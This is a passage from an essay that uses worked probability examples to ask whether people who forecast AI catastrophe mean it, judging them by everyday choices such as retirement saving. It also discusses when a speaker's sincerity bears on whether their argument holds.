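Suppose 100 people say the probability of AI catastrophe is 50%, and an observer thinks that 80 of them are sincere and that 60% of the sincere people save normally, compared with 90% of the insincere ones. Then 48 sincere and 18 insincere people save normally, so each of these 66 people has a 73% chance of being sincere, down from 80%. Of the 34 people who have stopped saving, 32 are sincere, so stopping raises the chance to 94%.

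These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them, and they should differ between people who give different probabilities. In each of the table's illustrative cases, the observer starts out 80% sure that the speaker is sincere.

| Stated probability | Sincere people who save normally | Insincere people who save normally | Chance of sincerity if the speaker saves normally | Chance of sincerity if the speaker stops |
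|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% before retirement | 95% | 97% | 80% | 87% |
| 50% before retirement | 60% | 90% | 73% | 94% |
| 99% within ten years | 20% | 90% | 47% | 97% |

Normal saving is almost no evidence about whether someone who says "10%" means it, because nearly everyone who gives that number would save normally, sincere or not. But if someone who says "99%" saves normally, an observer should doubt that they mean it. Bloom's suspicion of the professor would therefore have been much more reasonable if he had learned that the professor was saving normally.

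The results also depend on why insincere people might stop saving. If 40% of insincere people would stop for the publicity, and 40% of sincere people who say "50%" would also stop, then stopping wouldn't help distinguish the two groups. Soares's choice would be better evidence if he had kept it private, though observers then wouldn't know about it.

Two observers can agree on how often sincere and insincere people stop saving and still disagree about whether a particular person is sincere. A cynic who initially thinks only 20% of people who say "50%" are sincere should lower that to 14% for someone who saves normally and raise it to 50% for someone who stops saving. Even after that increase, the cynic would be much less trusting than the first observer was at the start.

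Critics often list several ordinary choices at once, but these probably aren't independent evidence. If they were, and Ruth saved normally, kept her job and gave nothing away, applying the same 60% and 90% rates to each choice would lower the chance that she is sincere from 80% to 54%. But a person who hates change, or who has three children to support, is likely to make all three choices, so the second and third may add very little once the observer knows about the first.

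Dividing people into sincere and insincere also hides the most likely effect of the evidence. Suppose that of the 80 sincere people, 50 use their number when they make financial decisions and 30 hold it as a compartmentalised belief. If 42% of the first group and 90% of the second save normally, then 60% of sincere people still do. The observer's view of someone who saves normally should then change as follows.

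| Kind of speaker | Before learning about their saving | After learning that they save normally |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, and uses the number in financial decisions | 50% | 32% |
| Sincere, but keeps it separate | 30% | 41% |
| Insincere | 20% | 27% |

Normal saving is better evidence that a person doesn't use the number when making financial decisions than that the person is lying. On these figures, Ruth most likely means what she says and has never applied it to her pension.

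### When sincerity matters to whether the number is right

When someone publishes their reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe, readers can judge those reasons without knowing whether that person is saving for retirement. Similarly, a valid proof is still valid if the mathematician who published it privately doubts the theorem.

Arguments about AI are less conclusive than proofs, though, and readers can't check every step. They have to trust the author not to leave out inconvenient evidence, and often to weigh conflicting evidence fairly. An insincere author is more likely to omit evidence or weigh it unfairly. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes AI extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. If he is right, readers should be more suspicious of what companies choose to publish, but an argument they can check themselves is no weaker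 because a company made it.

Sincerity matters most when the listener can't see any of the evidence. An employee who has worked with an unreleased model may say it frightens them but be forbidden to explain why. The listener has to judge whether the employee means it, whether they are competent and whether they are exaggerating.

Even then, one ordinary choice shouldn't change a listener's estimate much. Suppose a listener would adopt an expert's 50% estimate if the expert were sincere, and would otherwise stay at 5%. If the listener is 80% sure that the expert is sincere, their estimate should be 41%. They should lower it to about 38% if they learn that the expert saves normally, and raise it to 47% if they learn that the expert has stopped saving. These figures assume that the listener defers completely to a sincere expert. Someone who has also studied the arguments should change their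 estimate by less.

Counting how many people sincerely hold a view can also mislead. If ten researchers all say "50%" because they trust Christiano, a listener who has already taken his view into account learns little about AI from their answers. Alexander points out that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. That is good evidence against a marketing plot, but it adds less to the case for danger if those experts didn't reach their conclusions independently.

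A listener could learn more about someone's judgement from their record of checkable predictions than from their savings. By Alexander's account, he argued in 2022 that larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Both men presumably meant what they said, but Alexander was right, because GPT-4 could do the sums. That is a reason to take him more seriously on how capable AI will become, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI would kill anyone.
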